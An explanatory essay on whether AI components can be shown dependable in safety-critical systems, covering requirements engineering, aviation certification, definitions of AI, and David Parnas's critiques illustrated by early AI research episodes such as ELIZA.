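# Can AI systems be engineered to behave dependably in safety-critical use?

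## What must engineers know about software that lives depend on?

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people or do comparable damage. It runs in aircraft controls, railway signals, radiotherapy machines and pacemakers. Engineers must show that it will work before anyone relies on it. Over some fifty years they have developed methods for doing so, and regulators, above all in aviation, have based approval procedures on those methods. Nearly all of these methods and procedures were developed for programs that people write line by line. In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a computer instead sets a program's behaviour by fitting it to examples. People have long disputed whether anyone can supply comparable evidence for AI. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the software engineer David Parnas (1985) argued that AI methods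 do not produce systems people can trust, and he was still arguing this more than thirty years later.

*Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) defines a dependable system as one that people can count on to produce the consequences its designers intended, with no adverse effects, in its intended environment. The Council does not count a system as dependable, however well it runs, if nobody knows how dependable it is. Because no large system is dependable in every respect, a claim of dependability has to state the property, the conditions under which it holds, and how far one can rely on it, preferably as a number.

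### The traffic light

When a city installs traffic lights at a crossroads, its requirement, R, is that cars from the two streets don't collide. R is about cars, but the computer controlling the lights can only read its sensors and switch lamps. The engineers therefore give it a specification, S, about lamps: never show green to both streets at once.

Does S guarantee R? Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, put this question to their software students at the University of Waterloo, and the answer is no. Nothing about lamps implies anything about cars until someone adds facts about the world: drivers obey the lights, and their brakes work. These facts are the domain knowledge, D. The full relation, which the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed in the 1990s, is

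D, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left. Facts about the world, together with the specification, must imply the requirement.

The formula also separates verification from validation. Verification shows that the system meets S. For the traffic light, that means showing that the program never switches on both greens at once, and in principle a computer can check the whole argument. Validation shows that S is what the users and the world need, which brings in D and R. That argument can rarely be entirely formal, as the National Research Council committee pointed out, because someone who knows the junction has to confirm what drivers do there.

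Each of the three letters can be wrong, and the results differ.

Suppose S forbids two greens at once but lets one street's green begin the instant the other's ends. A car that lawfully entered at the end of its green may still be in the intersection when a car from the other street hits it, even though the program satisfied S and both drivers obeyed the law. S is too weak, and it needs to also require a few seconds of red in all directions between greens.

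If the power fails or drivers ignore the red light, D is false. The derivation of R from D and S is still valid logic, but it no longer applies to this crossroads. Godfrey and colleagues advise engineers to assess how likely each assumption is to fail and how serious the consequences would be, then decide whether the system should detect the failure and react. Where power cuts are common, S can require a backup battery that keeps the lights flashing red in all directions, which turns the junction into an all-way stop. The designers could even use steel walls that rise out of the road on red, so that safety no longer depends on drivers obeying the light. It would still depend on the walls and the power supply, so some assumptions always remain in D.

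Finally, the requirement R may also be wrong. Traffic lights that stay red in every direction forever satisfy "no collisions", and "cars do not collide" leaves out pedestrians. No proof will expose this kind of mistake, because the proof takes R as given. The National Research Council committee described a lethal example. An American soldier in Afghanistan entered the coordinates of an air strike into a satellite-positioning receiver, saw a low-battery warning, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The designers had made the device reset its coordinates to its own location after a battery change. Three soldiers reportedly died. Nobody had written down the requirement that a target must lie some safe distance from the person requesting the strike, and the committee thought a hazard analysis should have produced it.

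False domain knowledge has also caused well-built systems to fail. On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a tailwind. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were under load, which was taken as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. According to the official accident report, in a transcription published by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the left gear touched down nine seconds after the right, 1,525 metres past the runway's threshold. The reversers and the ground spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft) began to work only then. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and struck an embankment, and one crew member and one passenger died. The National Research Council committee judged that the software had met its specification flawlessly. The error was in D, which included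 the false premise that an aircraft is in the air if a landing gear is not under load. The committee also noted that the official report blamed the crew for not abandoning the landing, while listing the software's deficiencies among its recommendations.

Assumptions about people are even harder to pin down. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined the aircraft's safety analysis. Boeing had made assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to an unintended activation of MCAS, an automatic function that pushes the nose down. The NTSB found that the pilots' actual responses did not match those assumptions.

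### Why a program is not like a bridge

So far the fault has not been in the program itself. Writing a correct program is also hard, and Parnas's explanation of why is still the clearest. He gave it in a set of short essays that he submitted when he resigned from a panel advising the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s.

Parnas observed that most traditional engineering deals with systems described by continuous functions. A small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so such a system "can contain no hidden surprises" while its parts stay within their normal range. Engineers can therefore test a few cases and infer how the system will behave in all the cases in between. For example, if a beam bends by two millimetres under ten tonnes and by four under twenty, an engineer knows roughly how far it will bend under fifteen.

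A program moves through discrete states, and changing one bit can send it down a different path. Discrete machines existed before computers, but they had so few states that engineers could test every one. Computer hardware has enormous numbers of states, but it consists largely of many copies of small circuits, each of which engineers can test exhaustively. Neither approach works for software, because it has far more states than the non-repetitive parts of the hardware, and programmers seldom have reason to write the same thing twice. Even a routine that only compares two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than five centuries.

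The National Research Council study includes an example of a hidden software fault. On 14 September 2004, the air traffic control centre for southern California lost all voice contact with its aircraft. A timer in the software had counted down to zero and shut the system down, and the backup failed within a minute of taking over. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow at least five times, and onboard collision-avoidance equipment prevented collisions. Nothing had worn out, and the system could have worked throughout any test that ended before the timer reached zero. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew of the fault and had ordered a restart every 30 days, but wrongly assumed that people would always carry it out.

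Parnas saw two partial remedies. Programmers can divide software into modules small enough for a person to analyse completely, and they can use mathematical logic, which can handle discontinuous functions, instead of the calculus that engineers use. In 1985 he considered both worthwhile but insufficient, because modules interact in more ways than a human mind can follow and the logical formulas were harder to read than the programs. He called the underlying difference between software and other engineering fundamental and did not expect any technology to remove it.

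His phrase about surprises needs qualifying, because a continuous function can be very steep. Continuity rules out jumps, but it does not limit how far the output moves when the input changes by a given small amount. For beams, engineers know that limit from the physics. The difference matters for neural networks, most of which compute continuous functions of their inputs and still surprise their makers.

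### One in a billion

How reliable a system must be depends on what happens when it fails, so one device can have different targets for different failures. The National Research Council committee gave the example of a railway signal. A wrong "stop" once in 10,000 hours might be tolerable, since it only delays a train, while a wrong "go" would be tolerable only once in 100 million hours, a target 10,000 times stricter.

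Civil aviation has the best-known scale. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts the failure conditions of a large aeroplane by severity and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
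| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so nobody can confirm the last figure by flying one aircraft.

The figure of one in a billion flight hours comes from rough estimates that British regulators made when they certified Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That allowed one severe accident in ten million hours from all system failures together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of one in a billion hours.

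The FAA does not treat the figure as a goal for accident rates, nor does it accept a calculation alone as sufficient. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. The figure also suits hardware failures better than software design errors. Engineers can measure how often a hydraulic pump fails, but a design error in software is either present or not, and chance affects only when the situation that triggers it arises. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so it asks for "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding and removing errors. The process must be more rigorous when the possible failure is more severe.

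### How conventional critical software gets built

Developers of airborne software follow DO-178, a standard the industry first issued in 1982 and has since revised. It has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on the aircraft's operation. The developers begin by writing down the requirements. They link each one to the parts of the design and code that implement it and to the tests that check it, so that a reviewer can spot a requirement nobody implemented or code nobody asked for. Other people review the documents and the code. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests exercised. At level A, the tests must show that each yes-or-no condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, the rule "give green if the other street is red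 and either a car is waiting or the timer has run out" has three conditions and eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests satisfy the criterion.

The record of civil avionics is excellent, and the National Research Council committee found software implicated in only a handful of incidents. It was less sure that the prescribed steps were the reason. Andy German and Gavin Mooney, in a 2001 comparison that the committee cited, found no discernible difference in remaining defects between software certified to level A and software certified to the less demanding level B, and some of those defects were relevant to safety. In a survey of practitioners, 59 per cent said that the strict coverage test rarely revealed errors and 12 per cent said that it never did. The evidence for even conventional software is therefore partly indirect, because it rests on a good process and a good history, and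 the link between them is imperfectly understood.

Changing software is particularly dangerous. The US Food and Drug Administration traced 242 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to faulty software, and 192 of them came from defects that programmers had introduced while maintaining it. The National Research Council committee's rule was that makers must treat a modified system as a new one and re-examine the evidence.

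### How a learned component gets built

Now suppose the city adds a camera to the crossroads to delay the next green light while a vehicle is still in the junction. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a vehicle looks like, so the developers train a neural network to recognise one. The network is a long formula of multiplications, additions and a few simple non-linear steps. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, and there may be thousands or many billions of them. We write θ for all the parameters together and f_θ(x) for the network's output for picture x.

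The developers collect pictures x₁ to x_N and label each with the right answer y, "occupied" or "clear". They choose a loss, ℓ, which is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Training is the search for parameters that make the average loss small:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The computer starts from random parameters, calculates whether raising or lowering each one would reduce L, adjusts them all slightly in those directions, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The developers then measure the error rate on labelled pictures that they kept out of the training. If the rate is low enough for them, they usually freeze the parameters. The component is then a fixed function and learns nothing more until someone trains a new version.

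Little of the conventional process carries over unchanged. Engineers cannot trace an individual parameter back to a requirement, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing from reading a million of them. The code that evaluates the network is a few short loops, and processing a single picture may execute nearly all of it, so structural coverage is high after one test and means very little. Most importantly, training minimises L, an average over examples, so L can be very low even if the network misses every motorcycle at dusk, provided the collection held few of them.

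A learned component also changes the role of S in the formula. An engineer can write "report 'occupied' whenever a vehicle is in the junction", but no logic connects "vehicle" to patterns of pixels. Daniel Berry's talk on requirements engineering (RE), *Origins of RE for AI* (2023), contrasts this with ordinary software, where D and R rest on observation and S is a matter of logic. With a learned component, he concludes, engineers must also establish by observation whether the system meets S, and logic plays almost no part.

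### Deterministic, predictable, correct

Arguments about AI and safety often conflate three properties, though a system can have one without another. A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. It is predictable if its developers can say beforehand what it will do. It is correct if its behavior meets the specification.

A controller that always shows green to both streets is deterministic and entirely predictable, but it will kill someone. One that picks the next street by coin toss but never shows green to both is correct by the specification S, even though it is not deterministic. The frozen camera network is deterministic, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware, but its developers may be unable to predict its output for a new picture without running it. Berry calls the behaviour of AI "stochastic", meaning subject to chance. That is slightly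 misleading for a frozen network of this kind, because the chance lies in which pictures it receives from the street. Many chatbots, however, are deliberately designed to choose among likely next words partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers.

Parnas's own complaint is about predictability. In a 2019 letter that Berry quotes, he wrote that developers of safety-critical products are obliged "to know exactly what their product will do in all possible circumstances". He extended the complaint beyond neural networks, conceding that developers of ordinary software rarely meet this standard either, because they build systems that are too complex and too badly structured.

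Taken literally, the standard requires more than D, S ⊢ R does. To establish D, S ⊢ R, engineers need to know in advance only the properties of the software's behaviour that the requirement depends on. At the crossroads, they know enough about the lamps if they can show that the two streets never have a green light at the same time, even if they cannot predict which street will go next.

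## What does "artificial intelligence" mean, and does it matter for safety?

Parnas argues that AI methods do not produce software people can trust, so it matters a good deal which methods he means. In his 1985 essays he pointed out that people used "artificial intelligence" in two quite different senses, which he labelled AI-1 and AI-2.

AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. AI-2 is a way of writing programs, known as heuristic or rule-based programming. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often works but is not guaranteed to be right. The developers of an AI-2 program study human experts, usually by asking them what rules they follow, and encode those rules so that the program tackles the problem as the experts seem to. Because AI-1 is defined by the problem and AI-2 by the technique, a program can fit one definition without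 fitting the other.

Parnas gave examples of programs that meet one definition but not the other. A program that recognises speech by Bayesian mathematics, calculating which words most probably produced the sounds, is AI-1 because understanding speech used to take a person. It is not AI-2 because it doesn't use people's rules of thumb. A program that uses heuristics to construct parsers, the parts of a compiler that break a program's text into its grammatical pieces, is AI-2 but not AI-1 if it works only for a family of grammars that an existing algorithm already handles.

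He also noticed that AI-1 has "a sliding meaning". In the Middle Ages people thought that arithmetic required intelligence, and now they regard it as mechanical. Once people see how a program solves a problem, they stop calling the program AI. Read literally, the definition would always count a pocket calculator as AI, since arithmetic once took a human mind. The meaning slides because people change their minds about whether a task ever needed intelligence.

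The definition of AI-1 doesn't cover how a program works. Parnas distrusted AI-2 but had no objection to AI-1. He had seen outstanding AI-1 work, which used the same sound scientific methods as work that nobody called AI.

That distrust does not clearly apply to the camera network at the crossroads. The network is AI-1, because spotting a vehicle used to take a person, but it is not AI-2 as worded in 1985, because no expert dictated its rules. By 2017 Parnas had broadened his criticism. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a column in the magazine Communications of the ACM, he quoted an early doctoral thesis that defined a heuristic program as one that "does not always get the right answer", and he called machine-learning algorithms heuristic. That definition covers both the camera network and the Bayesian speech recogniser he had exempted in 1985, since both make mistakes. But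 the same column also described heuristics as rules based on experience without support from theory, which probably exempts the speech recogniser again. The meaning of "heuristic" therefore shifts too, and what Parnas observed about rules collected from experts does not automatically hold for trained networks.

### Five meanings and a demand for measurement

In slides for a talk in Montreal, *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Parnas listed five things that people may mean by "AI":

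1. automation, which is the meaning in play when someone argues that AI is useful
2. a program that appears intelligent
3. a program whose methods are meant to mimic human thinking
4. a program that uses heuristics and so does not always work
5. a lazy way to solve a problem, in which the developers skip the analysis and let the program learn on the job

The old AI-2 has been split into two categories, mimicry and heuristics, and learning is a new category. The camera network automates a task and sometimes makes mistakes, but it does not quite fit the description of learning "on the job", because its developers froze the parameters before they installed it. That difference matters more for safety than the label does, because tests on a frozen network stay relevant, while a network that keeps learning in service becomes a modified system with every update.

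Parnas told his audience not to use terms they could not define, and added that "Definitions in science must be based on measurement." On this view, a definition should come with a procedure for settling disagreements about whether something fits it. "Intelligence" has no such procedure that everyone accepts. Parnas takes Alan Turing, the British mathematician sometimes called the father of AI, as his model for handling such a word.

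### What Turing put in place of "Can machines think?"

Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if ordinary usage determined what "machine" and "think" meant, a Gallup poll could answer the question, which he thought absurd. In the same paragraph, he replaced it with a question "closely related to it" and expressed in "relatively unambiguous words".

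The new question is about a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Anyone can measure this by running many games and counting the mistakes. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

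Parnas writes that Turing, in his paper, rejected the question "Can machines think?" as unscientific, never treated his replacement question as equivalent to it, and never proposed a test for machine intelligence. Much of this is right, since Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and offered no definition of thinking.

But Parnas leaves out Turing's next sentence, which predicted that by the end of the century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". A paragraph earlier, Turing had written, "We cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem", because opinions would differ on whether the substitution was fair. He also called the game "our criterion for 'thinking'". He took seriously the objection that a machine might think very differently from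 a person and so lose, but he answered that nobody need worry about this if a machine did play well. This suggests that he took success as good evidence of thinking and failure as inconclusive. Parnas is right that the game is not a definition, but it is tied more closely to thinking than he allows, and Turing's text gives some support to people who call it a test of machine intelligence.

Parnas also claims that Turing did not try to design a machine that could pass. This is hard to reconcile with the last part of Turing's paper, where he says that the problem is to find out how to programme a machine to play the game. He estimated that sixty programmers might manage it in fifty years if none of their work was wasted. He wanted a faster way, so he proposed writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He had taught one small machine a few things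 this way, but he thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Although this is only a sketch of a design, Turing was plainly trying to work out how to build a machine that could pass.

The same pages contain an early description of the problem with learned components. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would "often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He added that learned processes do not give completely certain results. This did not worry him, because the machine only had to play a game. Parnas, who is concerned with machines that can hurt people, holds that "We cannot trust a device unless we know how it works."

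Parnas demands both measurement and knowledge of the mechanism, but in Turing's game an interrogator can measure how well a machine plays without learning anything about how it works. Parnas himself relies on this distinction when he cites ELIZA, a 1960s program that some users took for a person although it contained no knowledge of the topics of conversation.

### The founders' conjecture

The field takes its name from a plan for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it", without defining intelligence. They hoped to make machines use language, form concepts,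 improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". That last phrase matches the definition Parnas named AI-1 thirty years later, and the word "now" allows the set of such problems to change over time.

The seven topics in the proposal include both problems and techniques, and one of them is "neuron nets", the ancestors of today's neural networks. So even at the start, AI meant more than encoding experts' rules. McCarthy and colleagues also singled out well-defined problems, meaning those where a machine can check whether a proposed answer is valid. That distinction is more useful for safety than any definition of intelligence, because a program that guesses does little harm if a reliable check rejects its wrong guesses in time.

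Machine learning does not fit well with the founders' conjecture. The founders hoped to describe a feature of intelligence precisely and then program it. The developers of the crossroads camera had no such description, so they used training instead.

### What counts as AI in law and in standards

Lawmakers have to define "artificial intelligence" to make clear whom their rules cover. Under Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, an AI system runs on machines and has some degree of autonomy. It pursues objectives, which its developers may or may not have stated, and it "infers" from its input what to produce. The result may be a decision, a forecast, a recommendation or a piece of text, and it can affect either the physical world or a virtual one. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so a network with fixed weights qualifies.

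Whether a program meets the definition depends almost entirely on the word "infers". The autonomy requirement excludes very little, since even a program that produces a recommendation from data someone typed in meets it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) therefore explain inference at length. The Commission, the EU's executive, recognises two families of technique: machine learning, in which the system learns from data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which people encode facts and rules and the system draws conclusions from them. Programs that only execute rules written by people are outside the definition. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, and the Commission warns that no list can settle every case automatically.

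The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use a much looser definition, which places no condition on method. Their *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A note adds that such systems can use AI-related techniques, but the standard defines artificial intelligence as research and development on AI systems, so the explanation is circular.

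Three systems show how far the definitions diverge: an ordinary traffic-light controller, whose rules a programmer wrote; a medical expert system, which chains together rules collected from doctors to suggest a diagnosis; and the camera network.

| Definition | Traffic-light controller | Medical expert system | Camera network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | Arguably when new, hardly now | Yes | Yes |
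| AI-2 | No | Yes | No, on the 1985 wording |
| AI Act, with the guidelines | No | Usually | Yes |
| International standard | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes |

The controller can count as AI under AI-1 because police officers once directed traffic by hand. It also counts under the international standard because it makes decisions to meet an objective that people set, as a thermostat does.

Expert systems are hard to classify under European law. The European Commission's guidelines name early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, but also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems*, a February 2025 commentary by lawyers in Data Protection Report, says it is unclear why the Commission included expert systems, given what it excluded, and where they would fall out of scope.

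The line is hard to draw because identical products could fall on opposite sides of it. Suppose the expert system asks ten yes-or-no questions. Its developers could run the inference engine on all 1,024 possible sets of answers, store the results in a table and ship only the table. The Commission's exclusion covers programs with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of their life cycle, so this product would presumably still be AI. If a doctor had written the same table by hand, it would be a list of human-written rules and would not be AI, even though it would give every patient the same advice, including the same mistakes.

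The Commission's definition excludes some learned components, such as a machine-learning model that approximates cloud physics within a weather simulation and another that predicts network traffic to allocate a satellite's bandwidth. Training sets the behaviour of these models just as it does for the camera. The definition also excludes chess programs that search through possible moves and score positions by fixed heuristics, although they are among the clearest examples of what Parnas complained about in AI-2. The Commission treats long use as a sign that a system performs only basic data processing. Under this official guidance, a method can stop counting as AI as it ages, which is the shift Parnas noticed in AI-1.

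### Does the loose label do any harm?

In his Communications of the ACM column, Parnas mainly objects that the term "AI" hides the mechanism. He accepts that the mechanism may be sound, such as good logic applied to accurate information or a well-structured algorithm that someone can show to be correct. But it could also be a statistical inference from data of doubtful origin or a set of heuristics with unknown limits. The label is the same in every case, so it is not evidence for or against the product.

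One can reply that engineers use loose terms all the time. "Machine" covers both a can opener and a nuclear reactor, and no one tries to certify machines in general. Aviation's ceilings apply to failure conditions, whatever kind of part causes them. If assessors look at each system's method and use, a vague term like "AI" doesn't hinder them. Parnas himself gave similar advice in the 2018 slides. He recommended asking anyone who says a product uses AI what they mean by it and what the method is, because the answer may turn out to be good.

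In *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, a letter to Communications of the ACM, Uri Kartoun, a reader of the 2017 column, suggested that computer scientists develop an equation for the risk of AI. He modelled the idea on the astrophysicist Frank Drake's equation for estimating how many civilisations in our galaxy might be able to communicate. Parnas answered that without a definition "no formula can reliably predict the risk of using it". For AI as a whole he is surely right. A failure rate needs a count of failures and a count of uses, and nobody can count uses of AI without agreement on which systems it includes. Even with an agreed list, the rate would average chess programs with medical devices and describe neither. But the objection does not apply to a particular system. A city can estimate how often its crossroads camera misses a motorcycle without deciding whether the camera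 is intelligent or counts as AI.

The term "artificial intelligence" is most harmful when its meaning changes in the middle of an argument. Parnas saw this with "robot", which first named the almost human workers in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and now covers vacuum cleaners and bomb-disposal devices, so an ordinary machine seems more marvellous because of its name. His list of five meanings suggests a more serious case. A hospital manager might hear that AI has cut dispensing errors, when the "AI" was a barcode scanner that checks each packet against the prescription. She might then buy a neural network that calculates doses because of that record. But the evidence was about automation, and it doesn't show that a learned component is dependable, even though both are called AI.

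Critics can make the same mistake in reverse if they see a rule-based program fail and conclude that "AI" can't be trusted. That failure is not evidence about trained networks, and a case against them has to rest on how they behave.

A legal definition of AI may give a manufacturer a reason to argue that its product is not AI. The European Commission expects the AI Act to place no requirements on the vast majority of systems that meet the definition, which weakens that incentive. But falling outside the definition does not make a product safer, and the doctor's table of 1,024 answers can still contain one that would kill a patient.

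Parnas would prefer researchers to ask narrower questions, such as whether a computer can safely control the speed of a car that is following another. Engineers can make that question measurable by stating the minimum gap, the range of speeds and the kinds of road. They can then ask the same question about a hand-written controller and a trained network, though they will need different evidence for each.

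## What does the record of early AI research show?

Parnas formed his opinion of AI in the 1960s, as a student and then a professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University. His 2017 column in Communications of the ACM draws most of its evidence from incidents of that time. He was well placed to see them, because by 1966 he was teaching alongside Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, and Robert Floyd, a pioneer in the theory of programming languages. But he chose the stories to support an argument, and for several of them his memory is the only source.

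### The penny-matching box

Around 1964 a graduate student named Robert Dupchak built a small box that played matching pennies. In this game, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. The box only stored its opponent's past moves and played as if the patterns would repeat, but it beat Parnas and his colleagues so consistently that they thought it must be very intelligent.

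Dupchak died in an accident before he could publish, so nobody can check his design or his scores, but similar machines are documented. David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built one from relays and described its games against people and other machines in *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*. In 1953 his colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a simpler one. LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* gives a short program based on Shannon's idea, and its rule is easy to follow by hand.

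The program wins if it guesses the player's choice. It classifies each situation by whether the player won the round before last, whether he then repeated his choice or switched, and whether he won the last round. For each of the eight possible situations, it keeps a tally of how often the player next repeated his choice and how often he switched. If the two counts are equal, the program guesses at random. If one is ahead by one, the program predicts that behaviour 75 per cent of the time, and if it is ahead by two or more, the program always predicts it.

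Suppose a player has just won twice in a row with heads and feels his luck must be about to turn, so he switches to tails. The table shows four occasions when he has won twice in a row with the same side. He follows his hunch on the first two, and then he learns how the program works.

| Occasion | Tally so far | Program bets on | Player | Player's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Level | Either, at random | Switches | 50% |
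| Second | Switching, by 1 | Switching, 75% of the time | Switches | 25% |
| Third | Switching, by 2 | Switching, always | Stays | 100% |
| Fourth | Switching, by 1 | Switching, 75% of the time | Stays | 75% |

If he had gone on switching, he would have lost on the third occasion and every later one. Instead he has brought the tally back to level and can repeat the sequence. His chance of winning averages 62.5 per cent over the four rounds, so a player who does this in all eight situations wins about five rounds in eight, though he has to keep eight tallies in his head. A player who knows nothing about the program can still break even, on average, by tossing a coin for each choice, because his choices then have no pattern to find.

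Success at matching pennies doesn't require much machinery either. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) rebuilt both Bell Labs machines in software for *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*. Shannon's simpler design beat Hagelbarger's, and the researchers' own simple predictor beat both.

Parnas concluded that a machine can look clever without being so, and that it would be dangerous to depend on such software in a serious application. The box supports the first conclusion, but whether the second holds depends on the application. A fraudster has good reason to study a bank's fraud detector and break the pattern it relies on, while a weather forecaster faces no such opponent. Patterns can also change without an opponent. Engineers need other ways to look for this distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives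 in use.

### ELIZA

ELIZA is the best documented of Parnas's cases. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s to imitate a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) includes a typical conversation, in which the user types that her boyfriend made her come here and the program replies "Your boyfriend made you come here". The program looks for a keyword, splits the sentence around it, changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and fits the pieces into a stock reply. If it finds no keyword, it gives a vague prompt or returns to something the user typed earlier.

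Weizenbaum reported in his 1966 article that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, which supports Parnas's account. Parnas also argues that ELIZA, by passing as human, showed that Turing's imitation game does not test intelligence, but those users weren't playing the game, since nobody had asked them to expose a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked interrogators to chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once and decide which was human. The interrogators picked ELIZA only 23 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to adopt a human persona, 73 per cent of the time.

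So ELIZA mostly fails when the other party is suspicious. People who are not on their guard will still confide in a program that has no information about their problem, and nothing in the conversation alerts them to this.

### Two doctoral theses

As a new professor, Parnas asked Newell and Floyd, separately, how to recognise a good thesis topic. Both described the same thesis, Newell as a good example and Floyd as a bad one. It presented an AI program that generated a parser from the grammar of a programming language. Newell liked it because it showed AI solving a practical problem. Floyd objected that nobody could tell him which grammars the program could handle, and that he could prove it handled fewer than known mathematical methods did. These objections are consistent, because one can prove that a program handles only grammars within a certain class without knowing exactly which of them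 it handles.

Parnas doesn't name the thesis or its author, so his memory is the only evidence for the conversations. The technical point is easy to confirm, because programmers still use generators built on mathematical methods. Bison, for example, works by default on a precisely defined class of grammars and reports a conflict when a grammar falls outside it. A heuristic generator with unknown limits can't give that warning, so its user may not discover the problem until the parser misreads a program.

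The other thesis, from 1967, described a program that purportedly "understood" both drawings and English. A user drew figures with a light pen and typed questions such as whether there was a triangle inside a rectangle. Parnas, who was on the examining committee, asked to try the program and found one input after another that made it fail. Simon, the thesis supervisor, replied, "The system was not designed for antagonistic users."

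The author was probably L. Stephen Coles, then a graduate student at Carnegie. The institute published his *Syntax directed interpretation of natural language* in 1967, and he gave a conference paper, *An on-line question-answering systems with natural language and pictorial input*, the following year. This is an inference from the matching place, date and pairing of language with pictures, and the catalogue entries don't confirm the failures or Simon's remark. *Talking with a Robot in English* (Coles, 1969) describes a system that used a theorem prover for its reasoning. That is a sound method for the reasoning step, but it can't correct the program's misreading of a sentence.

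Other researchers had doubts about programs of this kind at the time. In a 1970 survey of question answering, Simmons called the existing methods effective beginnings but "of questionable generality". He thought a program with a dictionary of thousands of words might need entirely different methods.

A student's prototype can show that an idea is feasible even if a determined examiner can make it fail, and Parnas does not claim that anyone planned to sell this one. Simon's defence would be adequate if the thesis had stated which drawings and questions the program could handle. It is weak if the claim was simply that the program understood them, because users who aren't trying to break the program also stray outside unstated limits. For example, a program might decide whether a triangle is inside a rectangle by comparing their leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points. This works as long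 as the rectangle is upright. If someone draws the rectangle at a slant, a small triangle just outside one of its sides can still lie within those extremes, and the program wrongly answers yes.

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that picked up phrases from its users on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because people had taught it to post racist messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote in his apology that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this one.

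### Asking people how they do it

Parnas's teachers told him to design character recognition programs by interviewing readers. A reader might say, for example, that she tells a B from an 8 by its straight left side, but that rule fails on a hastily written B with a curved left side. Readers could recognize characters but couldn't explain how they did it, and according to Parnas, the rules they proposed consistently failed in testing.

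Parnas adds a story about a German psychologist who asked Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of AI research at MIT, how to translate "artificial intelligence". They invited him to an AI conference to find out. Afterwards he proposed "natürliche Dummheit", natural stupidity, because AI researchers were asking chess players how they chose their moves and then programming the answers. Parnas says he was not there and cannot vouch for the story.

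Psychologists have since found some support for the point behind the joke. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave wrong explanations of their own behaviour. But Simon himself, with Anders Ericsson, argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that what people say while working on a task can be good evidence, even if their explanations afterwards often are not.

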